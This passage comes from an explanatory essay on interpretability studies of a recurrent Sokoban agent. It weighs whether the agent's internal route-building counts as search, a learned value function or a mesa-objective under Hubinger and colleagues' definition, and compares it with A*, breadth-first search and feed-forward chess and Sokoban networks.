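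The textbook search was A*, which repeatedly takes the most promising position it has found and examines every move from there. The most promising position is the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. In this comparison, the estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. The number of positions A* examined in a level was only weakly correlated with the number of thinking steps the agent needed.

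The weak correlation is good evidence that the agent doesn't examine positions one at a time, but it was already unlikely to do so, because an empty 8×8 playing area allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, and six thinking steps give the network only 18 iterations. A network that extends many routes in parallel needs time in proportion to their length, and levels that required more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions. The correlation is therefore compatible with the parallel search that Bush's team describes.

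The probe may have missed simultaneous plans. It reports only the highest-scoring direction for each square, so it can't show two routes that send the same box in different directions. Its training data also left out the first five steps of each game, when routes probably compete most often. The path channels store a separate number for each direction, and in those channels the 2025 analysis found two routes for the same box active together until one suppressed the other.

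The agent thus generates competing partial plans and selects among them, which the 2024 paper could not show. It also evaluates them to some extent, since negative numbers spread back along a route that runs into a wall and weaken it. However, Taufeeque and colleagues note that the network has no unified representation of the state and handles each box separately. A* searches over the positions of all the boxes together, which matters in Sokoban because boxes can block each other. The path-channel analysis doesn't show the network comparing two complete plans for a level, such as two orders in which to move the boxes.

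### Does the agent represent an objective?

The 2025 paper states that the Sokoban agent settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Earlier researchers argued that transformers are mesa-optimizers because they fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, but the paper considers this hardly agentic. It treats the strength of the numbers in the path channels as a learned value function. Strength spreads along a route, drops at obstacles and determines which route survives.

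The paper adds that this value function differs from the training reward in a benign way. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path strengths "do not capture plan length at all".

The network has two quantities that could be called values, and the claim applies to only one of them. The probes showed that its estimate of future reward depends on how many steps remain. This estimate is a separate output that training uses to adjust the parameters. The network doesn't use it to choose a move, but the path strengths do affect that choice.

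The experiment with two half-built routes is evidence that the networks ignore route length. The network chose the longer route when both needed the same number of extra squares to complete, and the shorter route when the longer one needed one more square than the shorter. A system that subtracted a penalty for each square should have chosen the shorter route both times.

This shows that the network doesn't add up the length of each route and compare the totals, but length may still affect the strengths. In ordinary play, strength fades as a route grows, so a route that has to grow further arrives weaker, which works somewhat like a penalty on length. The experiment may have hidden this effect because the researchers had already put most of both routes in place.

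The shape of the routes may also have affected the result, since the network extends straight routes more strongly than routes that turn. A single level can't separate the effects of shape, direction and length.

The mismatch with the reward seems harmless at this scale. Six extra pushes lower the reward by 0.6 points, while an agent that finishes a level in 30 steps earns 11.

### An objective or a way of building routes?

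An objective should rank two finished routes in the same order however the system found them, but the path strengths don't do this. In the experiment, the ranking reversed when the longer route had one more square left to build, even though the board and the two complete routes stayed the same. The strengths therefore depend on how much of each route the network has built, as well as on the route itself.

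A defender of the 2025 paper could reply that scores also change during ordinary search, as when a chess program revises its score for a move after looking further ahead. But that score estimates something fixed, the result of playing the move, and more computation should usually improve the estimate. Once one route is ahead, the Sokoban network suppresses the weaker one, so it may never correct an early mistake about which is better.

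Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding paths, is a closer comparison. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. It is a search, and it explicitly tests whether it has reached the target, but it doesn't compare the lengths of complete routes. It finds a shortest route only because it explores nearer squares first.

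The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes seems to have the same origin. We can test whether such a preference is a goal by separating a route's length from the time it takes to build. An agent that aimed for short routes would choose the shorter route even when the longer one took no more time to build, but this agent chose the longer one. The same explanation fits the levels in which Bush's team opened a shortcut during a game and the agent sometimes ignored it, since a finished route can suppress a new one before the new one is complete.

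In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, short routes are part of the agent's behavioural objective on ordinary levels, but probably not part of a mesa-objective. If the network scored routes by length, a researcher could look for that score and change its weight, but if the preference for short routes comes from timing, the researcher would have to change how quickly or strongly the filters extend routes.

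Connecting each box to a target is a better candidate for a mesa-objective. The network's filters build routes that tend to do this, but the analysis doesn't identify a separate score for how well a plan does it. The agent is therefore not a mesa-optimizer if "explicitly represented" is read strictly, but it is a simple one if any internal signal that selects between plans counts as an objective.

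Whether the agent meets the definition may matter less than whether it consistently pursues a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The Sokoban agent is some evidence that search isn't sufficient, because it selects among routes but in one level keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target until time runs out.

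### Lookahead without recurrence

Taufeeque and colleagues announced their agent in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on the LessWrong forum, presenting it as the clear-cut mesa-optimizer that researchers had lacked. One commenter asked what evidence showed that the network used its extra time for search rather than for extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper feed-forward network would. The commenter added that Hubinger's definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search.

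This was a fair criticism of the post, which relied on the agent's behaviour. The later work on path channels addresses much of it by showing routes growing, competing and disappearing inside the network. Another commenter suggested lengthening a corridor in one level to see whether the agent could skip steps that involve no decision. The team's zig-zag levels are a similar test, and the agent's failure on the larger ones fits a procedure that has to build its plan square by square.

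The contrast between search and a deeper feed-forward network is also less sharp than the question implies, because feed-forward networks can learn to look ahead. The 2024 paper describes the plan in a residual network without recurrence as causal, but the experiments it reports on that network only read the plan with probes. Probing any single layer gave an F1 score of at most 63.9%, much worse than probing all the layers together, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

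Bush and colleagues provide the causal evidence, using a different residual network with 24 blocks, which they trained on Sokoban for 250 million steps. Probes for the boxes' directions became more accurate up to about layer 10, and probes for the player's movements up to about layer 16, so the network seems to plan the boxes' routes first and then work out how the player should walk. By editing the plan in the first layer, they could usually make the agent take the longer route, both when walking and when pushing a box.

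Plots of four levels show the plan developing from layer to layer, much as it develops from iteration to iteration in the DRC. By layer 10, the network had a successful plan for two of the levels. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that training can produce this kind of planning without weight tying.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good moves a few turns ahead, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations. Bush and colleagues point out that the study doesn't investigate a broader ability to plan. Taufeeque's team thinks Leela probably plans too, but says it isn't clear whether it does so iteratively.
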